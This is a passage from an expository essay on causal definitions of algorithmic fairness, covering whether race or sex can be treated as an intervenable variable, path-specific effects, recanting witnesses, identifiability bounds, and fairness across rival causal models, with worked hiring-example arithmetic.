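The first assumption doesn't hold for someone who thinks an applicant's chances should not depend on their race, even if fewer students graduate as a result. For that person, the dominating policy has a defect that the utility doesn't include. The theorem also doesn't measure how much better the dominating policy is. The difference could be one graduate in 100,000.

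Silva does not discuss this theorem but objects that counterfactual fairness was a way of choosing what information a prediction may use, and that a college allocating scarce places should add other goals afterwards. This separation is reasonable, but it gives up the guarantee for the final decision unless someone checks that decision too. Silva also takes seriously the worry behind the graduation figures. A student admitted on the strength of what they would have achieved without discrimination still faces the same obstacles at college. Silva suggests sharing the burden of failure, for example through public funds or easier transfers between programmes.

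Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, argue that the usual loss of accuracy comes from testing fair predictions against biased records. They define a fair world in which the protected variable has no effect on the outcome, transform the data to approximate it, and find in simulations and in American mortgage data that fairness then no longer reduces accuracy. Much of this result follows from their definition of a fair world, which gives all groups the same rate of good outcomes. The argument is strong when the record is a prejudiced manager's rating, but much weaker when it is a degree, because a student who drops out has no degree, even if an unequal school system is to blame.

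### What would settle the dispute

To find out whether a rule with equal admission rates is counterfactually fair, researchers would have to measure some of the hidden variables, such as how people learn or how well prepared they are, and check whether rates are equal within each level. Comparing admission rates more carefully won't settle the question. When two ways of inferring ability disagree, as in the law school data, it is a sign that neither is good enough yet.

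The loss from adopting the causal definition is easier to investigate. Nilforoshan and colleagues used invented coefficients, and a college could replace them with estimates from its own applicants. The important quantity is how much the effect of group varies between people with the same record. If it varies little, a lower cut-off comes close to counterfactual fairness with little loss. If it varies a lot, the college could collect more information about opportunity and preparation to distinguish applicants with the same test score. The college could also report how many graduates and how many target-group students it would lose under the best fair policy, which a general theorem can't provide. People who agree on these numbers may still disagree about whether the loss is worth accepting so that no applicant's chances depend on their race, because that is a moral question.

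## Can a person's race or sex be treated as a variable to change?

A rejected applicant may ask, "Would I have got in if I had belonged to the other group?" The dispute about costs assumes that this question has an answer, but some statisticians, lawyers and philosophers doubt that it does when the group is a race or a sex. The same doubt doesn't arise for a program's input, because anyone with access can change it.

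### No causation without manipulation

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland popularised the slogan "no causation without manipulation". In his framework, a treatment's effect on a person is the difference between their outcome with it and their outcome without it, so both outcomes must be possible for the same person. A pill meets this condition because a patient could either take it or not. Holland thought race did not meet it, because race is an attribute and a person whose attributes changed would no longer be the same unit of study. On this view, "She was refused because of her race" describes only an association between race and refusals across a population.

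Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, distinguishes two objections to treating race as a variable to change. One is that nobody can assign people a race. The other is that we can't change someone's race at a given moment without also changing their past. At 23, Murphy, a black comedian, walked around New York in white make-up for a television sketch, but if he had really been white, his childhood, education and manner of speaking would have been different. Similarly, we can't ask how many people would have taken the Washington metro on inauguration day in 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been sworn in, without also changing the election.

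The first complaint is weak. The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had confused what we can define with what we can measure. Suk and Lyu side with Holland in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), but they mention Pearl's example of the moon, whose pull causes the tides although nobody can move it.

Counterfactual fairness has a partial answer to the second, because it recomputes everything that the protected variable affects. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) describes it as keeping the person's other features the same, which fits the interface test better. In the hiring example, only the two background values, both 2, stay fixed, so they are the only basis for saying that this is still the same applicant. Suppose the applicant beat the model's prediction by working unusually hard in response to unfair marking.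 In group 0 there would have been no unfair marking to respond to, so it is unclear why that background value should stay at 2.

Kasirzadeh and Smart are mainly concerned with choices that go unstated. They consider the claim "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." One tradition in philosophy judges such a claim by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which Nora is not Latina. This leaves open whether her neighbourhood or her parents' income stays the same in those worlds. A causal model gives an answer, but another modeller's graph may give a different one. They want designers to state which theory of race they hold, whom they consulted, and why they keep some facts fixed and not others.

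### When the effects are part of the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a more radical objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They think many of the things drawn as effects of sex in a causal graph are part of what sex is, as a social status.

They distinguish causing something from constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere rather than a cause of it. Their main analogy is religion. Suppose we draw a graph with arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the pope is infallible, and then ask for the effect of being Catholic with those two held fixed. This is easy to imagine for one person, since plenty of Catholics skip Mass. But if all Catholics gave up Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now, and the model would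 still calculate the effect as if it did.

The faulty assumption is modularity, the idea that we can replace one equation in a causal model without changing the others. Every intervention in a structural causal model relies on it. In the Berkeley graph, sex affects the choice of department, and both affect admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that people's view of maths as a male subject is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. If as many women as men applied to study maths, admissions officers would probably see female applicants differently, so the direct effect of sex on admission would change too.

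They support this with a thought experiment about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected everyone with attached earlobes would be behaving strangely and perhaps unkindly, but this wouldn't be the kind of discrimination that worries people when it is based on sex. Unlike earlobes, sex affects how others treat you in schools, careers and much else, and these patterns make a penalty for women a special kind of wrong. If we treat the patterns as effects of sex and separate them from it, the variable that remains is about as important as earlobe shape.

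This argument is strongest against counterfactuals about a whole society. Nabi and Shpitser look for a fair world close to ours, and Leininger and colleagues try to approximate one from data. In such a world, race might mean something quite different, and equations estimated from our world might no longer hold. The argument is weaker against a question about one applicant, because moving one person from group 1 to group 0 doesn't change anyone's ideas about the groups. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that changes to individuals are easy to imagine, but reply that causal graphs are supposed to describe general relationships, and that individual cases matter only as evidence about those relationships.

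### Where the direct path begins

If they are right, there is no fact about which paths are direct, because to isolate a direct effect we first need to know which variables are intermediate and which are part of the protected variable itself.

In the hiring example, the direct effect of group on the original score is the formula's 3-point deduction. The applicant loses another 4 points because members of group 1 more often choose general posts. Suppose we decide that this tendency is part of what it is to belong to group 1. Changing the applicant's group then also changes the tendency, so the direct effect becomes 7 points. We have changed only what the group variable includes, and the applicant's records, the firm's formula and the total difference of 15 points are the same as before. Yet those 4 points are now unfair under a path-specific definition that permits the effect of choices and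 forbids direct effects.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses the *Bostock* case, in which an employer fired a man for being gay. The majority of the US Supreme Court found sex discrimination, since the employer would have kept a woman attracted to men. The dissenters answered that the employer would also have fired a woman attracted to women. Both sides tested for discrimination by asking whether the outcome would change if the employee's sex did, but they disagreed about whether to hold fixed the sex of the people he was attracted to or his being gay.

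According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), path-specific methods change race at the top of a causal diagram and trace the effects down through it, as older methods do, and differ only in which effects they count as fair.

### Changing something more specific

Most replies replace race with something an experimenter can change. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the decision-maker instead of the applicant, with the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race as the treatment. This perception happens at a definite moment, after the applicant's education and work history, so an analyst can hold those fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view among researchers on causal inference.

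This approach solves the timing problem but, as Kohler-Hausmann points out, leaves out everything that race did to the applicant before the encounter. In the hiring example, it would find the 3-point deduction but miss the earlier employer's bias, just as the interface test does. Kohler-Hausmann also doubts that a decision-maker ever sees two candidates who are identical except for race. An employer may read the same high school diploma differently on a black applicant's résumé than on a white applicant's because of segregated and underfunded schools.

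Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific ones, such as changing how an employer perceives an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this because people don't agree on what race, or the perception of it, is. That seems too quick, since an employer can react to a name without anyone having settled what race is. The difficulty is that the specific interventions have different results. "Changing the applicant's group" in the hiring example could mean any of these:

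| What changes from group 1 to group 0 | Applicant's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 |
| The value the formula reads | 26 |
| How the earlier employer marks the applicant | 31 |
| How the applicant chooses posts | 27 |
| All three | 38 |

Counterfactual fairness uses the last row. If "group" is shorthand for these three changes, a modeller should be able to list them, but Kusner and colleagues' law school model includes no such list for race.

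Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only whether the decision would have been different with a different proxy, such as the applicant's name. A researcher could find out by sending an employer the altered application.

### Splitting the cause into parts

An approach from medical statistics gives path-specific effects an experimental meaning. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) starts from a trial in which some smokers quit and the rest continue. Smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure contributes to heart attacks. To find how much of the harm would remain if smoking no longer affected blood pressure, we need the nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for someone who smokes but has the blood pressure they would have had as a non-smoker. No trial can put one person in both conditions at once.

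Robins and colleagues split smoking into two components, nicotine (N) and everything else in the cigarette (O). In the trial the two always go together. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances don't affect blood pressure at all. Y(1, M(0)) is then the outcome for someone with N = 0 and O = 1, which means someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes. Once a manufacturer sells them, researchers can run a trial with four groups. The risks here are invented:

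| | No nicotine | Nicotine |
|---|---|---|
| No other cigarette substances | 3% | 4% |
| Other cigarette substances | 6% | 7% |

Smoking raises the risk of a heart attack from 3% to 7%. With nicotine-free cigarettes the risk would be 6%, so 3 of the 4 percentage points don't depend on blood pressure. Researchers can find this out with a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes, without setting anyone's blood pressure. If they had predicted the 6% from the original smoking trial, the new trial could also show that their prediction was wrong.

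We can split the applicant's group in the same way, into the three changes in the earlier table. Making the first two changes and leaving the applicant's choice of posts alone gives a score of 34, the same as the nested counterfactual. An employer could run something like this experiment on new staff by having managers mark work without knowing who did it and removing group from the formula. The experiment wouldn't change whatever leads members of group 1 towards general posts, which is the hardest component to change.

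The components have to be real, though. Robins and colleagues note that anyone can write down two copies of a variable and call them its parts, but such copies can't be used to predict what a trial would find. Each component must also act only along its own paths. Suppose the manager who marks down members of group 1 also tells them that they aren't suited to specialist work. Hiding names on the work being marked would then remove only some of the effect of the manager's prejudice. The rest would reach the score through what looks like the applicant's own choice.

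Suk and Lyu apply the method to exam questions. In the 1980s, a maths question about basketball on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, had the largest gap between the sexes: about 27% more men than women answered it correctly. In 2019, a New York algebra question required students to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three, which students still learning English might not know. Suk and Lyu consider the question "what if she had been male?" ambiguous, and instead ask how a girl would have answered if she had had a typical boy's exposure to sport.

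That question is clearer and more useful to an exam board, which can rewrite an exam question but can't change anyone's sex. But the analogy with cigarettes is loose. In Suk and Lyu's model, the component always matches the group in the real world, as nicotine always accompanies smoking. Exposure to sport doesn't always match sex, because many girls play basketball and many boys don't. It looks more like an ordinary variable that sex influences, and calling its effect part of the effect of sex raises again the question of what counts as part of sex.

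### Race as a summary of many features

In response to the constitutive argument, Mossé and colleagues accept that race may consist partly of social facts but deny that this rules out causal models of race. They think the mistake is to put race and the things that make it up in the same model.

They compare race with colour. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecked because the object was red and that it pecked because the object was crimson. Nobody could change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, so a graph with an arrow from "red" to "crimson" would make no sense. But we can have two models, one with exact shades and one with broad colours, and a rule that assigns each shade to a colour. The broad model is legitimate if the choice of shades doesn't matter, so that changing crimson to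 cyan has the same effect on the pecking as changing scarlet to turquoise.

On this account, race summarises features such as appearance, ancestry, name and education. Changing someone's race means changing some of these features so that the person would count as belonging to another race. Modularity has to hold within each model, but not between race and the features it summarises.

This answers the claim that race can't be a cause in any causal model, but it doesn't tell us which features to change. Mossé and colleagues note that replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé may affect an employer differently from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically black university. In the hiring example, the three ways of changing the applicant's group add 3, 8 and 4 points, so the group is less like red than like a mixture of colours that the bird treats differently. An analyst could combine the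 three effects into one figure, but would have to decide how to weight them. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions are partly moral. They think it is largely an empirical question whether race summarises its ingredients well enough to be useful as a cause.

### Tests that don't depend on the answer

If the objection is entirely right, and there is no fact about how an applicant would have fared with a different race or sex, the definitions divide according to what they require us to change.

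| Definition | What has to change | Affected by the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface test | The value a program reads | No |
| Proxy test | A name, or another proxy that someone can set | No |
| Demographic parity | Nothing | No |
| Response incentive on a shutdown button | The button | No |
| Response incentive on race | A person's race | Yes |
| Counterfactual fairness for race or sex | A person's race or sex | Yes |
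| Path-specific fairness for race or sex | A person's race or sex, along some paths | Yes, unless someone can set the components separately |

The remaining tests still require a moral judgment before anyone can call a result discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés and identical skirts. If the man gets fewer offers, whether that is sex discrimination depends on whether we think employers should treat a skirt on a man like a skirt on a woman. Kohler-Hausmann accepts audits with matched applicants as evidence of discrimination, but argues that they persuade us because most people already believe that applicants with matching credentials deserve the same answer, whatever their race.

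Under this objection, it no longer makes sense to ask whether the university's grade-prediction model has an incentive to respond to race. But a pupil can change schools, so it still makes sense to ask the narrower question of whether every optimal policy would respond to a change of high school, and the same graph can be used to answer it. The university would still have to decide whether that response is unfair, which requires knowing how race and schooling are connected.

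The objection doesn't apply when the protected variable is a secret, because someone can set its value. In the experiments on Google's advertisements, each browser could have had either browsing history, as Holland's rule requires.

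## Can data show influence along a path?

Even if we accept that an applicant's group could have been different and that the firm's causal graph is right, we may not be able to determine from data what the applicant's score would have been in the other group.

An analyst testing a program for noninterference can perform both runs and compare them, but a counterfactual compares a run that happened with one that never will. Pearl describes the same obstacle in drug trials. To find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated, we would have to treat that patient, who would then no longer belong to the untreated group. Testing the same people twice would solve the problem but is rarely feasible.

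An analyst can run the joined program, which combines the decision rule with a causal model, as often as they like. But someone has to write the causal model first, and two different models may fit everything anyone could observe.

### Two equations for the rating

In the hiring example, the earlier employer's rating is M = 10 - 4A + e_M. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each noise term is +2 or -2 with equal probability. Now replace the equation with

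M = 10 - 4A + (1 - 2A)e_M.

The new factor is 1 for group 0 and -1 for group 1, so a background value that raises the rating in one group lowers it in the other. This could happen if e_M stood for outspokenness, which the employer admired in group 0 and resented in group 1.

| | Original equation | New equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in group 0 | 8 or 12, equally often | 8 or 12, equally often |
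| Ratings in group 1 | 4 or 8, equally often | 4 or 8, equally often |
| The applicant's e_M | 2 | -2 |
| The applicant's rating in group 0 | 12 | 8 |
| The applicant's experience in group 0 | 13 | 11 |
| The applicant's score in group 0 | 38 | 30 |

Under the original equation, the applicant was a favourite and would have been one in either group. Under the new one, they got their 8 by keeping quiet and would have been a below-average member of group 0. Both equations predict the same records, and the same results from an experiment that assigned people to groups at random, or that also fixed their ratings, because flipping the sign of e_M doesn't change how often each value occurs.

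The choice of equation matters for the firm. If the cut-off for an interview is 36, the applicant would have had an interview in group 0 under the original equation but not under the new one. The formula M + 2L + 12A is counterfactually fair under the original equation but not under the new one, where it gives this applicant 38 in group 1 and 30 in group 0.

*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) defines a quantity as unidentifiable if two causal models can share the same graph and the same probability distributions but give different values for it. Otherwise the quantity is identifiable, so we can compute it from the data and the graph.

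Many causal quantities are identifiable. Their survey uses the example of a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire and may penalise those whose classes start the year at a low level. The system fires 5.8% of teachers with low-level classes and 5.8% of those with high-level classes. But school location affects both the level of the classes and the firing decisions. If we calculate the rates for each location and weight the locations equally, because they are equally common in the population, the system would fire 13% of teachers if every class started low and 4.4% if every class started high. This calculation requires the graph, including the arrows from location, but no equations.

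These two figures each describe a whole population under one intervention. But the applicant's counterfactual score depends on how a person's rating in group 1 correlates with the same person's rating in group 0, and nobody has ever observed both ratings for one person. Silva varied this correlation in the example of the college with equal admission rates.

### Averages and a hidden assumption

Data can tell us more about the average effect along a path. When the only acceptable path was the one through applicants' choice of posts, we needed the rating a person would have had in group 0 and the experience they would have had in group 1 with that rating. For a whole population, we can take the ratings in group 0 and, for each rating, look up the experience of members of group 1 who have it:

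Pr(M(0) = m and L(1, m) = l) = Pr(M = m | A = 0) × Pr(L = l | A = 1, M = m).

This gives an average corrected score of 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 for members of group 1, whose actual average on M + 2L is 18. The average corrected score is the same under both rating equations, but our applicant's corrected score is 34 under the original equation and 26 under the new one.

This gap between populations and individuals matters because path-specific counterfactual fairness is a condition on people with particular characteristics. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, show that an effect can be identifiable for a population but not for a subgroup. They also give a procedure that finds a formula for the subgroup's effect whenever one exists. They mention fairness as an application, since people may want to limit an unfair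 effect within a subgroup as well as overall.

Even the average depends on an assumption, which statisticians call cross-world independence. To multiply the two probabilities in the formula, we had to assume that M(0) and L(1, m) are statistically independent. M(0) is a rating in a world where the person belongs to group 0, and L(1, m) is their experience in a world where they belong to group 1.

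*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) explains cross-world independence with a trial of job-search workshops. Researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops and sent another 552 a booklet of tips. They expected the workshops to reduce depression, partly by helping people find work. To separate that part, we need to know how depressed people would be if they attended the workshops but had the employment status they would have had with only the booklet. Cross-world independence means that knowing someone's employment status after the booklet would not help us predict how depressed they would be after the workshop in a given employment status.

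A deliberately contrived example shows how this can fail undetected. Suppose that one coin toss decides whether a person would find work after the booklet, and a separate toss decides whether they would find work after the workshop. After the workshop, a person recovers from depression if and only if their employment status is the one they would have had with the booklet. A trial would find that half of those who attended the workshop recover, whether or not they have work, and researchers would find the same if they could also assign jobs at random. The formula therefore predicts that half would recover with the workshop and their booklet employment status, but everyone would, because their status would always match.

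No experiment could reveal the mistake, because we can learn someone's employment status after the booklet only by sending them the booklet, and how they feel after the workshop only by sending them to the workshop.

Analysts can assume cross-world independence without noticing, because it follows automatically if they write one equation for the rating and another for experience, each with its own independent noise term. Steen and Vansteelandt see this as a sign of how restrictive such models are. A "single world" model instead assumes independence only between variables under the same interventions, so an experiment could in principle check the assumption. Such a model supports fewer conclusions, and generally none about path-specific effects.

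Both of our rating equations satisfy cross-world independence, because e_M and e_L are independent in both. The assumption relates a variable in one world to a different variable in the other. It leaves open how one variable's values in the two worlds are related, so we can't use it to recover the applicant's own score.

### A rating that has to be 12 and 8

Now suppose people still object when the earlier employer's bias enters the score directly through the rating, but accept its effect on experience, perhaps because a client cares how experienced a specialist is and not how they gained that experience. Then the path from group through rating to score is forbidden, and the path from group through rating and experience to score is permitted.

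To correct the score, we set the rating to its group 0 value where it enters the score, but keep its group 1 value where it affects experience. Under the original equations, our applicant's rating is 12 in the score and 8 in the equation for experience. Experience stays at 9, so the score is 12 + 18 = 30. (The new rating equation also gave 30 earlier, but that is a coincidence.) Under the new rating equation, the corrected score would be 8 + 18 = 26.

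*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives conditions on the graph under which experiments can determine a path-specific effect. Experiments cannot determine the effect when a forbidden path and a permitted path leave the protected variable by the same arrow and separate later. Researchers now call the rating in this example a recanting witness, because it must respond to one value of the protected variable along one path and a different value along the other.

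With a recanting witness, data may not determine even population figures. The corrected score of a member of group 1 is M(0) + M(1) + 6 + 2e_L. Under the original equation, M(0) + M(1) is either 12 + 8 = 20 or 8 + 4 = 12. Under the new one it is always 16, because whatever someone gains in one group they lose in the other.

| Corrected score | Original equation | New equation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 0% |
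| 26 | 0% | 50% |
| 22 | 50% | 0% |
| 18 | 0% | 50% |
| 14 | 25% | 0% |
| Average | 22 | 22 |

With a cut-off of 30, either a quarter of group 1 or nobody in it would get an interview after the correction, depending on which equation is used. The corrected averages are the same under both equations only because the score adds the rating and the experience. If the firm multiplied them instead, the corrected average would be 62 under the original equation and 58 under the new one.

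Separate, independent noise terms don't help here, and neither does splitting the cause into components that someone could change one at a time. Robins and colleagues prove that the splitting approach stays closely tied to nested counterfactuals except when there is a recanting witness. Both paths in our example begin with the earlier employer's treatment of the applicant's group, so changing that treatment changes the rating along both.

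### Borrowing someone else's rating

One way around the problem is to use different people's ratings on the two paths. One path uses the applicant's own rating, and the other uses a rating drawn at random from people of the relevant group with similar background characteristics. This random draw is the "recanting twin". We then don't need to know how one person's two ratings are related, and we can compute the effect from data if we accept cross-world independence.

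*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well these effects substitute for the original ones. The two are equal when the outcome is a linear function of the variables and the witness doesn't interact with the later variable, as in the firm's formula. They always have the same sign if each path affects everybody in the same direction.

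Otherwise they can differ a lot. Le and colleagues simulated many combinations of effects, including ones where a path helps some people and harms others. Depending on the types of variable, the two methods ranked the paths' importance differently in 15% to 60% of the combinations and gave an effect opposite signs in 5% to 43%. These differences became more common as the correlation between a person's two values of the witness became more negative. Our two rating equations imply different values for that correlation, which no one can observe. The percentages depend on the combinations the researchers chose, which didn't come from any real application, and some of the differences in sign involved small effects.

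A twin effect is zero whenever the path affects nobody, so if the graph and the independence assumptions are right, an effect clearly different from zero shows that the path influences someone. A regulator who only wants to know whether a forbidden path is active could still use this test. An effect of zero doesn't show that the path is inactive, since gains for some people can cancel losses for others.

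The twin is a poor basis for correcting one applicant's score, because part of the correction would come from a stranger's rating.

### When nobody measured the witness

Many records omit the witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) estimates an effect in that situation, but only along a path that avoids the witness. In the hiring example, this would be the path from group through the choice of posts to experience and then the score. The rating keeps a single value throughout, which avoids the contradiction, but an analyst would ordinarily still need to adjust for the rating.

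Their method replaces the unmeasured witness with two sets of indicators that reflect it in different ways. They applied it to American survey data to study whether a college-preparatory track at high school raises adult wages by improving test scores. The witness was a group of traits such as self-discipline. One set of indicators covered lateness, absence and homework, and the other covered suspensions, fights and arrests.

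The estimated effect through test scores was a gain of $3.18 an hour (95% interval 1.17 to 5.20) for people with the traits they would have on the college track, and a loss of $3.47 (0.46 to 6.47) for people with the traits they would have on the general track. Wu, Bai and Cui suggest that academic ability without matching habits may lead to friction at work. They may be right, but the estimate also requires cross-world independence and other assumptions, for example that lateness at school can affect wages only through the hidden traits, and that the track can affect arrests only through them.

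In simulations with 1,000 people, their 95% intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time in one set-up and 91.7% in the other. Treating the indicators as the missing variable gave intervals that contained the true value only 21% to 34% of the time. All the simulated equations were linear, so this was a fairly easy test.

### How wide the bounds are

Data that don't determine an answer may still rule some answers out. Suppose a share p0 of group 0 and a smaller share p1 of group 1 pass an exam, and the groups are otherwise comparable. The chance that someone in group 1 who failed would have passed in group 0 is at least (p0 - p1)/(1 - p1), because a share p0 of group 1 would have passed in group 0, but only p1 passed. It is at most p0/(1 - p1), or 100% if that is smaller.

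| Pass rate, group 0 | Pass rate, group 1 | Chance that someone who failed in group 1 would have passed in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 44.5% | 30.4% | 20% to 64% |
| 60% | 40% | 33% to 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 89% to 100% |

The second row uses the Berkeley admission rates for men (1,198 of 2,691) and women (557 of 1,835). If the applicants were comparable apart from their sex and its effects, between 20% and 64% of the rejected women would have been admitted as men. This includes women who would have got in because, as men, they would have applied to a different department. The range doesn't show whether any particular woman would have been admitted. If the two rates were equal, the lower bound would be zero, so the data couldn't show that sex changed the outcome for any rejected woman.

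Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, pointed out that observational data can't always settle whether a model is counterfactually fair, so they bounded the effect instead. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, extended the approach to path-specific counterfactual fairness in every unidentifiable case. The method lists all the ways a person could respond (pass in both groups, in neither, or in only one) and treats the share of people of each type as unknown. It then finds the shares that make the effect as large or as small as possible while still reproducing the data. *PC-Fairness* calls identifiability a "critical barrier" to using causal fairness in practice, and says earlier methods avoided it with simplifying assumptions that can badly damage a model's predictions.

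Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, applied bounds to COMPAS, software that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. They sampled many causal models that fit the data and reported the range containing 95% of the results, rather than searching for the extremes. These ranges can be narrower than the true bounds. They also depend on which models the analyst considered likely at the start, and collecting more data wouldn't remove that dependence.

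Here is how much each change would alter the chance of a score above 5:

| Change | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From under 30 to over 30, direct path only | -23.5 to 0.1 |
| From female to male, indirect paths only | -5.8 to 17.4 |
| Female to male, for a woman charged with a misdemeanour, at most two prior charges | 7.9 to 47.4 |
| The same, charged with a felony | -6.3 to 31.0 |
| Female to male, for a woman charged with a misdemeanour, more than two prior charges | -35.6 to 6.6 |
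| The same, charged with a felony | -40.8 to -2.0 |

Four of the six ranges include zero. The other two show effects in opposite directions but hardly establish their size. Rho and colleagues report a negative direct effect of age, but the range for that effect just reaches zero, and their range for the same path averaged over all defendants is -0.4 to 9.8.

The range was narrowest for race, at 23.5 to 27.7 points, because of the graph. Their graph has no causal path from race to the score, only hidden common causes, so the direct and indirect effects are zero whatever the scores are. COMPAS therefore counts as counterfactually fair for race, and the whole gap between African-American and other defendants (25.4 points in the raw data) is classed as non-causal. Rho and colleagues argue that we should still treat the gap as unfair, because the software may be picking up something like a defendant's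 postcode.

A randomised experiment doesn't always narrow the bounds either. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, ask what share of people a treatment makes worse off along each path. They give an example in which the treatment leaves everyone as they were, but the direct path harms half the population and the indirect path harms the other half. Neither an average nor the share of people harmed overall would show this.

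They estimated these shares for Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to better neighbourhoods. On average the programme improved adults' mental health. The bounds on the share made worse off through neighbourhood poverty were 4% and 94%, which is almost uninformative. For the remaining paths the bounds were 32% and 46%, or 27% and 54% after allowing for sampling error. The experiment randomised only the vouchers, so both results also assume that no unmeasured factor affects where people lived as well as how they felt. Counterfactual fairness, like these shares, depends on comparing a person with the same person under a change, so it is hard to estimate for the same reason. Yan and colleagues do distinguish harm from fairness, but they describe fairness in terms of differences between groups.

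Wide bounds can still decide a case if every value within them leads to the same decision. Our applicant scored 26 on M + 2L. If only the rating equation is in doubt, they would have scored 30 or 38 in group 0. With a cut-off of 30, they would have had an interview either way, so the rejection was counterfactually unfair. With a cut-off of 36, we can't tell. If the experience equation might hide the same kind of reversal, the applicant could have scored as little as 22, so we couldn't tell at either cut-off. To learn more, we would have to find out why the earlier employer gave the applicant two extra points, and whether it would have given them to a member of group 0 for the same reason.

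## What survives when the causal model is uncertain or learned

The arrow from group to the earlier employer's rating could be wrong, as well as the equation for that rating. Suppose the groups are religions, and religion has no effect on ratings. The region where someone grew up affects both their religion and how strictly local employers rate people, but nobody recorded the region. Changing the applicant's religion would then leave the rating at 8. Experience would still rise from 9 to 11 through the choice of posts, so the score under M + 2L would be 8 + 22 = 30, not 38.

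The records look the same in both cases, with an average rating of 10 in group 0 and 6 in group 1. An experiment that assigned people to religions at random would distinguish the two cases, but nobody can run one.

| Formula | Actual score | Score in group 0 if group affects the rating | Score in group 0 if they only share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| M + 2L | 26 | 38 | 30 |
| M + 2L + 12A | 38 | 38 | 30 |
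| M + 2L + 4A | 30 | 38 | 30 |

The formula M + 2L + 12A was counterfactually fair under the original graph. If group and rating are instead related only through a common cause, the formula gives the applicant 8 points more than they would have scored in group 0. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, warns that a classifier designed to be causally fair will be unfair in use if its causal assumptions don't hold there. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), we often can't test such assumptions with the data we have, and sometimes can't test them with any data.

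Researchers have responded in several ways, which differ in how much they ask an analyst to assume.

### Several rival models at once

One response is to write down every model that somebody defends and require fairness in all of them. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether students need a job, which affects how much they study. Experts might disagree about whether race also affects study time by other routes, which hidden variables to include, or what counts as fair. A strict meritocrat could insist on using the hours a student actually studied. Each position gives a different model.

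Exact fairness in all the models is usually too much to ask. Here is how the hiring applicant's details would change in group 0 under three models that all fit the firm's records:

| Model | Change in rating | Change in experience |
|---|---|---|
| Group affects the rating and the choice of posts | +4 | +4 |
| Group affects only the choice of posts | 0 | +2 |
| Group affects neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the firm wants a weighted sum of rating, experience and group that gives the applicant the same score in either group. If it rules out the last model, it can use 2L - M + 4A. The applicant scores 18 - 8 + 4 = 14, and in group 0 would score 26 - 12 = 14 or 22 - 8 = 14 under the other two models. The scores match because the rating cancels out of the formula. If the firm also considers the last model possible, the weight on group has to be zero, because only group changes in that model. The other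 two models then require the remaining weights to be zero too, so everyone gets the same score. Russell and colleagues point out that, in general, each model adds conditions until only constant predictions satisfy them all.

Under a relaxed definition, a predictor is approximately fair if changing the protected variable, along with everything it causes, moves the prediction by at most ε. If a causal model gives only probabilities for the counterfactual, the change must stay within ε with probability at least 1 - δ. For example, the predictor M + 2L + 6A gives the applicant a score of 32. In group 0 the score would be 38, 30 or 26, depending on the causal model, so the difference is at most 6 points.

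To train such a predictor, Russell and colleagues compute each person's counterfactual features under every causal model. They add a penalty to the training objective whenever a prediction changes by more than ε, and choose the smallest penalty that achieves the required fairness. The finished predictor uses ordinary records, without the counterfactuals.

Averaging the fair formulas from different models may produce a formula that is fair in none of them. For example, M + 2L + 12A is fair in one of the first two models and M + 2L + 4A is fair in the other, but their average, M + 2L + 8A, is off by 4 points in both.

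Russell and colleagues tried the method on the law school data, using the Level 2 and Level 3 models from the 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness. As they tightened ε, the prediction error rose from that of an ordinary model towards that of a constant prediction. They also predicted reoffending in Broward County under two causal models with different arrows. Even with a small δ, their predictors were clearly more accurate than a constant one, and they approached an unrestricted model's accuracy as ε grew.

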